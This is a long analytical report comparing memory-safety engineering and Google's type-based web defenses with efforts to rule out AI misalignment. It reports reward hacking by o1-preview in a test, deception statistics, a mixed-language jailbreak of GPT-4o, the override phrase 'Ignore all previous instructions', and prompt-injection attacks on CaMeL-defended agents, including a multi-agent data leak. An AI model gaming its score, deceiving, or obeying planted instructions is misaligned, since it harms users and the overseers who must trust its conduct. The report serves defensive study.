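Google had already used defense by construction against another class of flaw, cross-site scripting. Suppose a shop's search page repeats the visitor's search term above the results. If the page inserts the term as HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display, the term can include a script. An attacker puts such a term into a link to the shop and persuades a customer to click it. The script then runs as if it were part of the shop's page and may send the customer's private data to the attacker.

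A programmer can easily fix one such bug by making the page treat the term as plain text. But a large application can have hundreds of places where text might turn into code, and different places need different treatment. The text may also have passed through a database, so the programmer can't easily tell whether somebody has already cleaned it. Christoph Kern, a security engineer at Google, used to recommend training and code review, as most experts did. These reduced the number of bugs but left too many. In *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024), Kern blames the design of the programming tools, which require developers to apply an obscure rule correctly many times.

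The method that his team applied to all of Google's JavaScript from 2018 appears in a paper by Wang, Bangert and Kern, *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*:

1. The team read the web standards and listed the browser functions that can run text as code.
2. They changed the compiler so that it rejects every direct use of these functions, however harmless a particular use may be.
3. They wrote replacement functions that refuse ordinary text and accept only special types, such as `SafeHtml`.
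4. A programmer can create a `SafeHtml` value from fixed text in the program, with a routine that strips out scripts, or with a template that cleans whatever the program inserts.
5. If none of these will do, the programmer can ask a security expert to review the code and exempt it from the ban.

A programmer who inserts the search term directly now gets a compile error. The program compiles once the term goes through the cleaning routine, because the result has the right type. As with Rust's references, the type contains the information the compiler needs, so the compiler doesn't have to follow the text through the whole application. The exemptions are like Rust's unsafe blocks. *Safe Coding*, a later Google paper, describes the general principle that experts examine the few components that do risky things, and the type checker verifies that everyone else's code uses them properly.

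Google protects its databases the same way. In SQL injection, an attacker's text becomes part of a database command. Google's Spanner database accepts commands from the company's programmers only as a `TrustedSqlString`, and the tool that builds these values offers no way to add arbitrary text. Kern calls SQL injection essentially a nonissue in Google's internal code.

Wang and colleagues counted cross-site scripting bugs that arise in code running in the browser. One product had 10 in the year before it adopted the method, 2 in the year of the change and 1 in the year after. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a split as uneven as 10 to 1 would occur only about 1% of the time. But the product's developers volunteered early for strict rules and may have been unusually careful.

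The figures for the whole company are better evidence. From early 2018, such bugs made up a steadily smaller share of the serious vulnerabilities that outsiders reported. A growing share of the remaining bugs were in old code that Google had exempted from the new rules, even though the amount of exempt code was shrinking. A general loss of interest among researchers could explain the first trend but not the second, so the rules probably did prevent bugs in new code.

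By 2024, Kern reported a much larger change. Ten years earlier, a big application such as Gmail had tens of cross-site scripting vulnerabilities a year. Now all the applications built on the new frameworks had a combined total in the low single digits. Nobody had ever reported one in the web version of Google Photos.

The method made little extra work for developers. In the early months, Wang and colleagues received fewer than eight exemption requests a week, while Google's programmers submitted around 10,000 changes a week involving JavaScript. By the end of 2020, less than 1% of the JavaScript files had an exemption. JavaScript's type systems are not sound, so a determined programmer could get around the checks, but like Rust's, the checks are meant to catch mistakes.

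Kern's team saw memory errors as the same kind of problem as SQL injection and cross-site scripting. Google's *High-Confidence, Scalable Secure Development*, a proposal for a talk to NIST, attributes all three to languages and interfaces that make mistakes easy. Google therefore had some evidence that prevention works across thousands of developers when it turned to memory-safe languages. Kern also gave the Android team feedback on its 2024 post about the results.

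### What the breakers contributed

Kern's results depend on people looking for flaws. Wang and colleagues measured success mainly by the number of reports that outsiders sent to Google's reward program, which has paid millions of dollars for cross-site scripting bugs. The case for memory-safe languages relies on similar counts, and Kern cites those from Chrome, Android, Microsoft and Google's Project Zero. Without that searching, a program with a thousand memory errors would have looked much like one with none until somebody attacked it.

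The people who searched for flaws also showed where existing defenses were weak, as in phone modems. Researchers had repeatedly demonstrated modem attacks at security conferences, and spyware makers used such flaws to install the Predator program on people's phones. According to Google, exploit sellers often offered fairly little for attacks on modems, which suggests that usable flaws were plentiful. Google says it responded to these trends by emphasizing modem bugs more in its reward program and by strengthening the Pixel modem. This is the clearest published case of attack research influencing a vendor's decisions, although it led first to mitigations, and the Rust parser in the Pixel 10 came later.

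For Android as a whole the influence is less direct. Google says it shifted to memory-safe languages around 2019 because memory-safety vulnerabilities were becoming more costly and complex to manage. But much of that cost exists only because people find and exploit flaws. A maker whose products nobody examined could save the money by leaving its memory errors unfixed. In that sense the business case depended on breakers. Their prestige was not strictly necessary, because an obscure report creates as much repair work as a famous one, but prestige helps attract people to the search.

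Evidence of security flaws gave companies a reason to change, but they also needed something to change to, which Rust provided. Schell's tiger teams had supplied plenty of that evidence in the 1970s, and Microsoft had over a decade of bug counts before it became interested in Rust.

It is hard to tell how much the counts mattered inside each company. The published explanations come from security teams recommending a decision their employers had already made, and they don't show how managers weighed bug reports against costs, speed and the wishes of programmers who liked Rust.

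### Government guidance

The US government joined in later. The National Security Agency (NSA) recommended memory-safe languages in November 2022. In December 2023 CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and its partners asked software makers to publish roadmaps for adopting them. A White House report followed in February 2024. "I would have never believed this", Kern said of the report on *What's in the SOSS?* (2024), OpenSSF's podcast on open-source security.

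In June 2025, CISA and the NSA published a joint guide. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes memory-safe languages as the most comprehensive mitigation for this class of vulnerability. However, ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?* reports that the agencies accept that other languages remain necessary in some places, for example where a company depends on old systems or outside libraries.

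These documents also use the work of people who find flaws. Eberly writes in *NSA and CISA Say Memory Safety is Now a National Priority* that the guide draws on incidents such as Heartbleed and BadAlloc. Heartbleed, which researchers disclosed in 2014, let attackers read past the end of a block of memory on web servers and collect passwords or keys. In 2021, Microsoft's researchers reported BadAlloc, a group of flaws in the memory allocators of small devices.

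Google and Microsoft had turned to memory-safe languages by 2019 or soon after, too early for the guidance to have been the reason. The guidance could matter more to companies that had not yet decided, since a security team can now show its managers an official recommendation.

### From idea to measured effect

Rust took nine years to get from Hoare's first work to version 1.0. Google announced support for Rust in Android six years later, in 2021, and published a vulnerability density for its Rust code four years after that. The clearest measurement of Rust's effect therefore came 19 years after work on the language began, and well over 20 years after Cyclone. The oldest languages that Hoare drew on date from the 1970s.

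For most of that time, nobody could have shown that work on Rust would reduce vulnerabilities. Mozilla paid for it in the hope of a better browser, and the large companies that later benefited contributed little before Rust 1.0. In 2006, a funder who wanted measurably better security within five years would have had no reason to choose Rust.

The work against cross-site scripting produced results much sooner. One of Google's largest applications had 31 such bugs in 2012, adopted strict templates in early 2013, and had four in the year to mid-2014. Kern's team only had to add types and checks to existing languages, not create a new one. Google keeps most of its code in one place and builds it with shared tools, so a small team could change the rules for all its programmers at once, whereas nobody has that kind of control over the world's C and C++ code.

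## Whether misalignment can be defined and checked like a memory error

Google's work on cross-site scripting shows that defense by construction can work for flaws other than memory errors. But both kinds of flaw had features that made them easier to rule out, and misalignment may lack some of those features.

### What made memory errors removable

- The definition ignores intent. Reading past the end of a block is an error whatever the programmer was trying to do, so a compiler can look for it without knowing the program's purpose.
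- Checks on the parts add up. Rust's compiler checks each routine separately, and the results together cover the whole program.
- Refusing some good programs is tolerable. A programmer whose correct program fails the check loses some time rewriting it.
- A failure can become a stop. If a check has to wait until the program runs, the program panics instead of corrupting memory.
- Programmers mark the exceptions. Reviewers can search for the word `unsafe` and start there.
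- Partial adoption helps. Each new component in Rust means fewer new memory errors, even if the rest of the product stays in C++.
- People can count the failures, as Google did for Android.

The definition matters most, because without one there is nothing to check.

Misalignment is too broad to compare with this list, so it helps to consider three kinds separately. Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Deception is leading people to believe something that the AI system takes to be false. An unauthorized action is anything an AI agent, meaning a model that can use tools such as email or a command line, does without permission.

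| Condition | Reward hacking | Deception | Unauthorized action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition ignores intent | Only where the task has an exact test | No, and it also depends on what the system believes | Yes, if someone has listed the permitted commands |
| Checks on parts add up | No known way | No known way | Partly, because permitted commands can combine into harm |
| Refusing good cases is tolerable | Often, during training | Unclear without a check | Usually, if a person can approve the command later |
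| Failure becomes a stop | No, it looks like success | No, it looks like honesty | Yes, if the check comes before the command |
| Marked exceptions | Possible: tasks without an exact test | No | Yes, as special permissions |
| Partial adoption helps | Yes, task by task | Little | Yes, unless an unguarded tool does the same job |
| Countable failures | Only those that someone notices | Only those that someone notices | Mostly, from logs |

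Unauthorized action is the kind of misalignment most like a memory error. Suppose a company lets an agent read a calendar and draft emails but not send them. Ordinary software between the model and the email server can hold the list of permitted commands and block all others. This check doesn't depend on why the model tried to send an email, and it works equally well for a badly trained model.

However, blocking commands that aren't on the list prevents only some of the actions the company would object to. If the agent may send emails, a permitted email can still contain a false promise to a customer. Permitted commands can also cause harm in combination. An agent that may read private files and post on a public website can publish the files, although each command passes the check. A function's declaration in Rust includes what its callers need to know about memory, but permission to post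 doesn't include any information about where the text came from.

Reward hacking is harder to define. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which OpenAI gave its o1-preview model a hacking puzzle. The model had to retrieve a secret text from another machine, but that machine failed to start. The model scanned the network, found the service that controlled the machine and started the machine. Williams-King and colleagues call this reward hacking because only retrieving the text counted toward the model's score. In a different job, the same steps would be good troubleshooting. Whether they count as reward hacking depends on what the testers wanted, which a log of commands doesn't show.

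Developers can avoid this difficulty for the few tasks that have an exact test. If a model earns its reward by writing a mathematical proof that a program can check, it has little room to cheat unless the checker has a bug or the theorem is badly stated.

A definition of deception has to refer to what the AI system believes, because a false statement may be an honest mistake. Counting instances of deception is also less informative than counting vulnerabilities. Williams-King and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that 0.38% of o1-preview's internal reasoning concerned intentional deception. That figure depends on how someone labeled the reasoning, and it misses any deception that the reasoning doesn't reveal.

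### Intent, learning and the outside world

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work at an engineering firm, gives the fullest argument that nobody could write the necessary specification. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* he replies to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called for hundreds of pages of documentation on how AI systems should behave. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do any mental work a person can.) Engineers who build a part that has to work the first time know exactly what it should do. For example, a sensor must report a measurement every so many milliseconds, with noise within a set limit.

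Byrnes asks what the equivalent specification would be for an AI system that founds and runs a company. Nobody could have given Jeff Bezos one in 1994, because part of Amazon's later success came from cloud computing, a business that did not yet exist. An AI system that built a company this way would be valuable because it did things its owners had not thought of.

Byrnes argues that it isn't enough to list what the system must not do, because a clever system that follows the letter of the list will find loopholes, however long the list is. If the system follows the spirit of the list, he says, the list could be the single rule "don't do bad things", but nobody knows how to build a system that reliably obeys that rule.

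Rust also enforces its rules literally. This works partly because programmers rarely look for loopholes. Attackers do look for them, so Rust's rules are a poor sandbox for hostile code. An AI system that searches hard for ways to reach its goal would be more like an attacker, which is probably the biggest weakness in the parallel between memory safety and alignment. This weakness applies much less to rules that leave nothing to interpret, such as a list of email addresses the agent may write to.

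People usually handle a vague concept by measuring something that normally goes with it. A developer might count customer complaints instead of harm. An AI system given the goal of reducing complaints may then make it difficult to complain. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

A second difficulty is that developers train an AI model's behavior instead of writing it. The model consists of billions of numbers adjusted by training, and nobody has identified a particular group of them as the routine for refusing dangerous requests. Developers usually add refusals late, through fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good responses. Williams-King and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which tools they would need to break into a car. It refused in English and in Japanese, but when they asked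 in Japanese for an answer in English, it listed a hammer, a crowbar and a screwdriver. They suggest that the training examples included both languages but no mixture of them. This is a single case and the explanation is a guess, but a bounds check rejects an out-of-range index regardless of the input that produced it.

Harm also depends on the world outside the computer, whereas a buffer overflow happens entirely inside it. The same dose of a medicine may cure one patient and poison another, so a checker that is given only the model's answer can't determine whether the advice is harmful.

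### Where the parallel holds better

Some harmful actions can be defined narrowly. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) suggest a login system that provably admits nobody without the right credentials, and a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They also point out that a whole system can have an exact specification even when one of its parts does not. For example, engineers can formally define a collision between a car and a pedestrian, although nobody can formally define what it means to recognize a pedestrian in a photograph.

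Engineers can also prove some properties of learned behavior. Suppose a neural network controls the temperature of a tank. Engineers can look for a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state of the system, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If they can prove that this number falls at every step until the tank reaches the right temperature, they know the tank will settle there, even if they can't explain how the network produces its outputs. The method suits systems with known physics, and there is no obvious function of this kind for a chatbot.

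Unlike the makers of Android and Chrome, who still have millions of lines of old C++, AI developers can train a new model from scratch and withdraw the old one. If someone found a training method that ruled out a kind of misalignment, they could apply it to all of the next model's training. But any guarantee that people established by examining the old model would not carry over to the new one. Rust's compiler applies the same rules to every new program, and the closest thing in AI is fixed software around the model, such as the list of permitted commands.

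### What security engineers make of the comparison

Williams-King and colleagues regard safety fine-tuning as another attack-and-patch cycle. Someone finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals), the developer trains the model against it, and similar prompts keep working. For 22 months, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" could override a developer's instructions to OpenAI's leading models. Attackers can also make image classifiers mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. About 9,000 papers on this problem had produced no satisfactory long-term defense.

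The paper also compares prompt injection, in which an AI system wrongly follows text in its data as an instruction, with memory corruption. A C program stores an attacker's text beside the address that determines what the program does next. A language model receives the developer's instructions and the user's text as one sequence of words. In both cases the attacker's data can become a command, and Williams-King and colleagues recommend strictly separating data from commands in both.

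The comparison explains the cause of the problem better than it explains how to fix it. A language designer can specify exactly which memory cells hold data. But a user may tell an agent to handle the requests in an email, and the agent then has to treat part of the email as an instruction. CaMeL, one of the designs in the next section, tries to separate instructions from data despite this difficulty.

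*Security Mindset* (2022) is more pessimistic. It was written under the name elspood by someone who had worked in computer security for over 20 years. One of elspood's clients received the same report of cross-site scripting every year, because its programmers kept adding filters for the latest attack instead of fixing how the page displayed text. After a decade of such work, elspood looked for ways to make whole classes of flaw impossible and found practical ones for roughly 80% of vulnerabilities in web applications. Buffer overflows disappeared when programmers lost direct access to memory. But elspood doubts that AI researchers would accept similar limits, and thinks alignment is probably several orders of magnitude harder than software security.

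However, elspood also sees a use for lists of known attacks, because the industry needed many examples of cross-site scripting before most people understood the right fix. elspood feared that alignment researchers would not get such examples, because the first real failure might be fatal. Today's models do provide examples of jailbreaks and reward hacking, though perhaps not of the failures a much more capable system would show.

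Another contribution to these discussions divides security measures into those that stop attackers from getting a first foothold, such as memory-safe languages, and those that stop a foothold from growing, such as sandboxes. Memory errors are dangerous because one corrupted pointer helps an attacker corrupt others, until the attacker controls the whole program. On this view, formal verification of an AI system belongs in the first group, and tools for looking inside a neural network belong in the second. In security, the market price of a working exploit is a rough measure of progress on both, but AI safety has no measure as good.

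### "Provably impossible"

elspood also claimed that security assurance requires formal proofs and that such proofs are impossible, citing Turing's halting problem. A commenter objected that Turing's result rules out only a program that gives a correct yes or no for every input. A checker may also answer that it isn't sure and ask the programmer to rewrite the code, as Rust's compiler does in effect. elspood largely agreed, and restated the claim: people could probably design systems that a program can check for alignment, if they can define the relevant qualities formally.

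Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, makes a much more ambitious argument, that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. One of its theorems concerns checking whether an AI system is safe:

1. Take a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false.
2. Build an AI system that reads a setting of the variables and does harm only if the formula comes out false.
3. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for every setting.
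4. A method that could decide whether any such system is safe could therefore also decide whether any formula is always true.

Deciding whether a logical formula is true for every setting of its variables is coNP-complete. A single counterexample proves that a formula is not always true, but no known method avoids an enormous search in the worst case. A formula with 300 true-or-false variables has more possible settings than there are atoms in the observable universe.

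The corresponding problem for memory errors is even harder, because by Turing's result no program can solve it in general. Rust's compiler therefore rejects any code it can't prove safe, and a checker for formulas could do the same. It could accept any formula of the form "A is true, or A is false, or something else", which is true whatever the "something else" is, and reject formulas it can't decide. Engineers who want approval would then build systems in a form the checker accepts.

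The same reply works against Yao's theorem about hidden traps. Someone can build an AI system that responds harmfully to a secret trigger, and make finding the trigger as hard as breaking a cipher. A conservative checker wouldn't have to find the trigger, because it would refuse any system it could not prove safe.

Yao argues that the worst case matters because a capable AI system will look for unusual situations in which its rules fail. This is a good reason not to rely on tests or average behavior, but it is not an objection to a conservative check, because such a check also covers the worst case.

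But the reply needs several things that Rust has and AI systems may not:

- There must be an exact specification. A checker can't refuse everything it cannot prove harmless if nobody has defined harm.
- Enough useful systems must pass. Programmers can write nearly all their code within Rust's rules, but a checker that demanded a proof about the full behavior of a present-day language model would probably refuse every one.
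- People must be able to fix what the checker refuses. Rust's compiler points to a line, whereas a developer whose model fails may have no better option than to train it again.
- Refusing must be safe. An email can wait for approval, but a car on a highway can't simply stop acting.

Panigrahy and Sharan show in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* that, under their strict definitions, no system can have all three properties in the title. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, although it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate, and it has human-level reasoning if it always matches or exceeds human ability. An accurate and trusted system must therefore do worse than people on some problems. The result doesn't show how many useful problems such a system would have to decline.

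Yao's other arguments seem weaker. One is that safe systems have "measure zero" among all possible systems of a given kind, so a random choice would almost never find one. In the published proof sketch, Yao observes that the boundary between safe and unsafe systems is infinitely thin, but that doesn't make the safe region thin, just as a country has area even though its border has none. In Yao's own experiment with simpler systems, 186 of 50,000 random samples (0.372%) met the safety threshold. Even if safe systems were extremely rare, developers might still build one, because they don't choose systems at random. Programmers write valid Rust programs even though almost no random string of characters is one.

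Another argument is that a system must see rare disasters to learn to avoid them, and that observing a one-in-a-million disaster takes millions of examples. This is a real difficulty for learning from experience, but a rule written in advance needs no examples, just as Rust's bounds check stops an overflow that has never happened before.

The paper starts from what Yao calls the enumeration paradox. People use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a task, but to teach a system every safety rule, they would need examples that only such a list could supply. A conservative rule can be much shorter than the full list, though. For example, a rule against sending any email stops an agent from sending harmful ones, and nobody has to list them. The paradox still holds to the extent that no short rule covers everything people mean by harm while allowing everything they want. Yao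 does not rule out limited systems that people can verify, or new designs that are "safe by construction".

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of such designs, which they call guaranteed safe AI, because they think tests alone can't give enough confidence. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without trouble, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, though a car with exactly that rate would still have a 37% chance of doing the same. The estimate also holds only if conditions stay the same, and other drivers may behave differently once they are used to such cars.

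A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI itself. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence that anyone can check, such as a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. For a self-driving car, the parts could work together like this:

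1. Engineers describe the situations in which the car will drive, including roads, weather, and the possible behavior of other drivers.
2. They write a ranked set of rules. Avoiding a pedestrian, for example, might rank above staying in lane.
3. The verifier tries to prove that the car follows the rules in all the situations described, or calculates how likely it is to break one.
4. While the car is driving, a monitor checks whether the real situation still fits the description.
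5. If it doesn't, a simpler backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of rules.

The design's stop is more elaborate than Rust's panic because the backup has to bring a moving car to safety.

Dalrymple and colleagues rate each part on a scale according to how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, only assumptions implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
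| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failure, as in fuzzing | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. On these scales, memory safety in Rust has a modest specification, at about level 3, and needs almost no world model, because the compiler only has to assume that the processor works properly. Even that assumption can fail, and attackers have broken formally verified software by exploiting the physics of memory chips. For misalignment, people would want a specification much closer to level 7. Higher-level specifications need a world model that covers more, eventually including human behavior.

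The proposal handles human behavior without predicting it. The model can list everything a person might do, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe in every case. This is conservative in the same way as Rust's borrow checker. The drawback is that a car that must be safe whatever pedestrians do may hardly be able to drive through a town.

The verifier relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. Finding one can take years of expert work, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it. An untrusted AI system could therefore search for proofs, because the checker would reject any bad ones. The system could also have access only to a theorem prover, which would leave it little opportunity to affect anything else.

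One of the paper's examples is a translator from C to Rust. The specification requires the Rust program to do the same job as the C program and to be free of certain classes of vulnerability. The world model describes the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. A proof would show that the translation preserves what the program does, which Rust's compiler doesn't check.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

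Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They first reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in a million, this bound is 99.9% after a thousand steps and 37% after a million. Someone still has to justify the value of ε.

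They also argue that an AI system capable of carrying out a dangerous plan would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This shows only that such a model could exist somewhere inside a neural network, not that people could read it or trust it. Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, and it is a good reason to write the assumptions down even where no proof is likely.

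In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that models of the physical world will ever be good enough for strong guarantees. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, such as the state of a patient's body, and that data is very hard to get. He adds that engineers have known about such limits for decades.

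One advocate of formal methods accepted most of Dickson's specific points but disagreed with his conclusion. He expects proofs to become easier to produce and more necessary as AI systems get much better at mathematics and attackers become much more capable. Better mathematics would help with the proofs, but it wouldn't supply the missing data. A more convincing reply is to settle for coarse safety rules that people can state exactly, and to put a verified gatekeeper between the AI system and the machines it controls.

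If the DNA synthesizer's specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the verifier only has to compare text, but if it forbids anything that could harm people, the verifier needs a model of human biology. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares the biological knowledge that some proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Checking against a list is feasible, but the list misses new pathogens, which a capable AI system might help someone design.

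Hatfield-Dodds welcomes formally verified software but argues that it cannot replace work on AI safety, partly because restricted systems would not be competitive. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) raise two problems with proofs in general. A formal definition of safety may be too narrow and allow a catastrophe, or a provably safe system may perform too poorly for anyone to use it. Rust faced a milder form of the second problem, and the language spread partly because its programs were fast.

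A narrow guarantee can still be useful as one protection among several. In an example from Dung and Mai, ten protections that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one of every ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if they always failed together. A verified gatekeeper and a model's safety training probably fail for different reasons, since a prompt that gets around the training doesn't change the gatekeeper's rules.

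### ARIA's program in 2026

The largest test of these ideas in this report is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, joint first author of the 2024 paper, initially led the program. The plan was to show that leading AI systems could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified gatekeepers.

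In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple explained why he had stopped the part of the program that would have funded a dedicated machine-learning team. He expected many of the necessary AI abilities to arrive soon without ARIA's help, and thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be chosen. Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. She writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised plan of May 2026, that the £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for writing specifications and for finding and checking proofs. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

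ARIA is putting £22 million into eight new projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and software that contains AI agents. The program is due to end in late 2027, so it is too early to judge the results.

Software meets most of the conditions that helped Rust, so the change of direction makes success more likely. But the program will also provide less evidence on whether anyone can specify good behavior for a general-purpose AI system. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. ARIA also funds six teams to study how specifications could reflect society's values, including how much risk is acceptable and who should decide. Rust's designers never had to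 settle such questions, because nobody disputes that a program should not read past the end of a block of memory.

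## AI designs that try to remove a whole kind of failure

Three designs try to rule out a whole kind of failure by changing how the AI system itself is built. CaMeL limits what text from outsiders can make an AI agent do, training-data filtering keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model, and Scientist AI is a plan for a capable system without goals of its own. CaMeL is working software that other teams have tested, while Scientist AI is still mostly theory.

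### CaMeL and prompt injection

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, which also mixes trusted commands with an outsider's text. In 2023 he proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools such as email, but never sees text from outside. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

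If the privileged model needs Bob's address from an email, the quarantined model has to supply it, and a hostile email can still trick that model into supplying the attacker's address. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) closes this gap with a system called CaMeL. The privileged model writes a short program, and an interpreter runs it while tracking where each value came from.

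Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in his last email and remind him of tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model might write this program, which resembles an example of Willison's:

```python
1  email = get_last_email(sender="Bob")
2  address = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", email)
3  send_email(to=address, body="Reminder: we meet tomorrow.")
```

The interpreter then takes these steps:

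1. It fetches the email and labels it untrusted, because outsiders can write emails. The privileged model never sees the text.
2. It passes the email to the quarantined model and accepts only an email address in return. The address came from the email, so it gets the same label.
3. Before sending anything, it checks a rule that allows sending only to trusted addresses. If Bob's address is not on the user's list, it asks the user to approve the message.

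An attacker might hide an instruction in the email telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox. This has no effect, because the program contains no line that forwards anything, and the model that could add one never reads the instruction. The attacker might instead write that Bob has a new address. The quarantined model may return that address, but the interpreter stops at line 3 and asks the user for approval. If the user approves without checking, the reminder goes to the attacker.

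The design guarantees that only the user's request and other trusted information determine which steps the program can take. Untrusted text can change the program's values and determine which of its existing branches run, but it can't add a step, however persuasive the text is.

CaMeL still trusts the privileged model. If that model had harmful aims, it could write a program to pursue them, and the interpreter's rules would block only some of the program's harmful actions. The design therefore removes one way for outsiders to cause unauthorized actions, but it protects much less against a misaligned model.

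### What the tests show

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for these attacks, simulates office work, a Slack workspace, a bank account and travel booking. It has 97 ordinary tasks and hides attackers' instructions in the data the agent reads. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

Other teams have found a much larger loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted run of CaMeL on the whole benchmark in which none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent solved only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran the banking tasks both with and without the interpreter's rules. They ran each of the 16 tasks three times, and their attack counts cover only the runs that finished.

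| Model | Rules | Ordinary tasks solved | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The rules nearly halved the number of tasks solved and prevented very few attacks. They prevented so few because, in about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool that a program for that task would never call, so writing the program first is normally enough to defeat the attack. The benchmark probably understates how useful the rules are, since an attacker who knew about CaMeL would concentrate on false addresses and account numbers, which only the rules can catch.

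In two of the five successful attacks, the privileged model undid its own protection. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the model wrote a loop, with a case for each tool, that could carry out any instruction in the file. This let the attacker's text control the agent again. With the rules on, the interpreter blocked these attacks too.

AgentDojo's attacks rarely succeed against the strongest recent models, even without CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted the benchmark to groups of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. But defenses that rely on training alone have failed against attackers who adapt to them, so a low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks is a poor substitute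 for CaMeL's guarantee.

CaMeL also needs more computing. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median AgentDojo task took 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output as with no defense. Somebody also has to write and maintain the rules. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that users who get too many approval requests may start agreeing to everything, and they say that CaMeL has not fully solved prompt injection.

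### When agents give each other instructions

Companies increasingly use one agent to hand out subtasks to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that such a system can be vulnerable even if every agent uses CaMeL. In their demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack. The coordinator got the data from a database agent and put the summary into a message to a notification agent. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

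The first two agents handled the planted text as untrusted data. The third received it in the coordinator's message, which it treated as a request from its user. Its privileged model therefore read the instruction and wrote a program that sent the applicants' details to the attacker.

CaMeL's labels disappeared when one agent called another, whereas the facts in a Rust function's declaration persist across calls. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by splitting each message between agents into an instruction and a set of labeled values. The receiving agent's privileged model receives only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool.

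Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix. These tests ran without the interpreter's optional rules, so they measure only the protection of the program's steps. On a second benchmark, of multi-step industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the task success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the fix lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Better models seem to cope better with having to plan ahead, which is encouraging for the design.

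### Holes in the tracking, and a proof

CaMeL's interpreter also fails to track some information within a single agent. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the second step doesn't run, so the interpreter never labels the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues point out that computer scientists have known about this kind of leak for decades. They also found that inserting an untrusted value into text can make it count as trusted.

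The first leak requires an unusually structured program, which a privileged model is unlikely to write by accident. Many of the holes in Rust's compiler are also unlikely to be triggered by accident. The second leak seems easier to trigger, since programs often insert values into text.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, to rule out such mistakes. Every value has a label, and every operation passes the labels on. They proved that untrusted data can't influence trusted results, and that secrets can't influence public ones, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The proof, verified by a proof checker called Lean, covers every program in the language, including those an AI model writes while the agent is running. CaMeL has no comparable proof.

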